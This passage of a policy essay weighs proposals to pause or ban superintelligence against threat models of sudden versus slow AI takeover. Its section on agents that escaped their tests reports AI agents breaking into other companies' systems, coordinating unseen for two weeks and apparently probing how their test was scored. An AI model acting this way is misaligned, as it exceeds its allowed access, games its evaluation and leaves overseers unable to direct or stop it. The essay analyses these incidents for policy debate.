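| 3. Liability | Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI pay for harm even if they weren't careless | No: it applies to ordinary accidents too |
| 4. Licensing | Developers of the most capable systems must guarantee safety and control before building them | No: it also covers misuse, such as an expert virology AI |

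The speed limit is roughly the combined computing speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre asks readers to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster than they do. Even if the staff were perfectly loyal and never got any smarter, the boss would have no idea what was going on. This gives people worried about gradual disempowerment a good reason to limit speed, but a limit on the total speed of one system wouldn't stop a thousand smaller ones from outpacing the people around them.

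Aguirre's argument depends most on runaway improvement when he extends the prohibition from superintelligence to human-level AI. He grants that human-level systems would arguably be manageable, though very disruptive. His main answer is that AI wouldn't stay at that level, because companies would keep competing and the systems could design better versions of themselves. If progress stalled or slowed greatly near human level, his liability and licensing rules might be enough.

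He would probably reply that superintelligence would be impossible to control however slowly it arrived. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. The fern's instructions would mean nothing, even if the company's bylaws required everyone to follow them. This reply would answer someone who rejects only the claim about speed, but it would not persuade someone who thinks powerful AI will follow instructions. The comparison provides little evidence either way because it leaves out training, which developers use to try to make AI follow instructions.

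### Agents that escaped their tests

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited AI agents that had broken out of their tests as a reason for the bill. Its main example was the OpenAI incident in July that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, including "We should obey collective", and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their models had hacked into other companies' systems.

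These incidents are good evidence that AI can pursue ends its developers didn't intend. METR, which investigated the OpenAI case, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. An AI can break into somebody else's computers even when its aim is that minor.

These incidents are much weaker evidence of sudden takeover. No model's capabilities jumped unexpectedly, and the OpenAI incident ended with an investigation of the agents rather than a takeover. It wouldn't count as loss of control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. But it does resemble how a slow takeover might begin, since OpenAI didn't know about the agents' behavior for nearly two weeks and so could not direct or stop it.

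The incidents support the bill's pause better than its permanent ban. A company that can lose track of a thousand agents needs stricter isolation and faster monitoring, and a pause could keep it from testing stronger agents until it has them. But a law could also require these safeguards without pausing anything else. Sanders would presumably answer that companies don't deserve such trust. His office complains that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stop if their AI outpaced their safeguards but took no meaningful steps to do so. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused some of its training for two weeks in August. But the complaint is still a reason for a binding law, and people can accept it without believing in takeover.

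### How each halt would end

The Sanders-Casar pause would end once the new department had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. This exit condition addresses misuse and loss of control but not job losses, since a model could pass every safety review and still replace a million clerks. Sanders's earlier data center bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), is better suited to that concern. The condition is also easy to abuse. A president could shorten the pause by filling the department with people who would write weak rules in a month, or prolong it by delaying the rules for years.

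The same bill's ban on superintelligence has no exit condition, and neither does the main prohibition in ControlAI's bill, but a later Congress or Parliament could repeal either one. That possibility may satisfy someone who wants public consent, though a simple majority could then approve something irreversible. The Statement on Superintelligence at least calls for strong public support.

PauseAI has the clearest condition unrelated to takeover. Even if developers could build safe and controllable AI, PauseAI would let them build it only under strong democratic control, because it considers superintelligence too powerful for one company or country. This demand applies whether progress is fast or slow, and whether or not AI is misaligned. But PauseAI doesn't explain who would vote or how large a majority they would need, and its proposed agency would approve training runs and releases without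 a public vote. The safety condition alone could also make the pause permanent, since PauseAI would never allow such systems if alignment turned out to be unsolvable.

Aguirre would leave the decision to humanity as a whole, after better science and a worldwide discussion. Scher and colleagues focus on alignment, but argue that governments would want at least some years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power even if researchers solved alignment quickly. That gives people with those worries a reason to continue an existing halt, but a weaker reason to start one, because governments could begin work on all of these problems now.

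### Whether milder measures would do

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues analyzed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2026 and found that it argued much more fully for the danger than for a treaty. The MIRI draft fills only part of that gap. Scher and colleagues explain carefully why a halt would need each of its parts, but spend much less time on why governments need a halt at all. Their main objection to using tight regulation and licensing instead is that nobody, including the regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, which doesn't answer a reader who already expects AI to obey.

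They would probably reply that supporters of a milder plan should have to show that it works. They point out that nuclear regulators already require strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10 percent risk and would kill far fewer people. This argument is persuasive if failure would be final, and a takeover that took a decade could be as final as one that took a week. But it doesn't apply to harms that people could survive and correct.

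The milder alternative to the Sanders-Casar bill is to adopt its rules and reviews without the pause. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as wanting "a more measured approach", although he praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously. Some industry critics objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar answered that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it will accept. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't cover what would happen if China kept developing frontier AI.

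President Trump opposes even the milder version. The day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, he told the United Nations that he was against a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Cappelletti notes that this put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had recently called for more government oversight, though not for this bill. The bill's penalties may also put off some people who would accept a regulator. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports prison terms of up to 20 years. A company that broke the law could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

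No proposal falls apart when the claim about speed goes, but several lose a great deal if AI stays obedient.

| Proposal | If AI could take over, but only slowly | If AI stays obedient | Hardest part to keep without sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Nearly all of it stands | Democratic control stands, but the GPT-4 line needs a new reason | The GPT-4 line |
| *A Narrow Path* | Stands, since 20 years would still buy time | Loses its main reason | One body for all frontier development |
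| ControlAI's bill | Stands, with a weaker case against automated research | Stands against coups and weapons, if licensing would fail | Life sentences for automating AI research |
| MIRI treaty | Caps, research limits and inspections stand | A looser cap with inspections might stand | Pre-emptive military strikes |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Stands | Stands against coups and weapons, if licensing would fail | The ban on self-modifying AI |
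| Sanders-Casar pause | Stands | Stands only if rules without a pause would come too late | Stopping all advanced development while officials write rules |
| Aguirre's four steps | All four stand | Accounting, liability and licensing stand, but the total cap needs another reason | Extending the prohibition to human-level AI |
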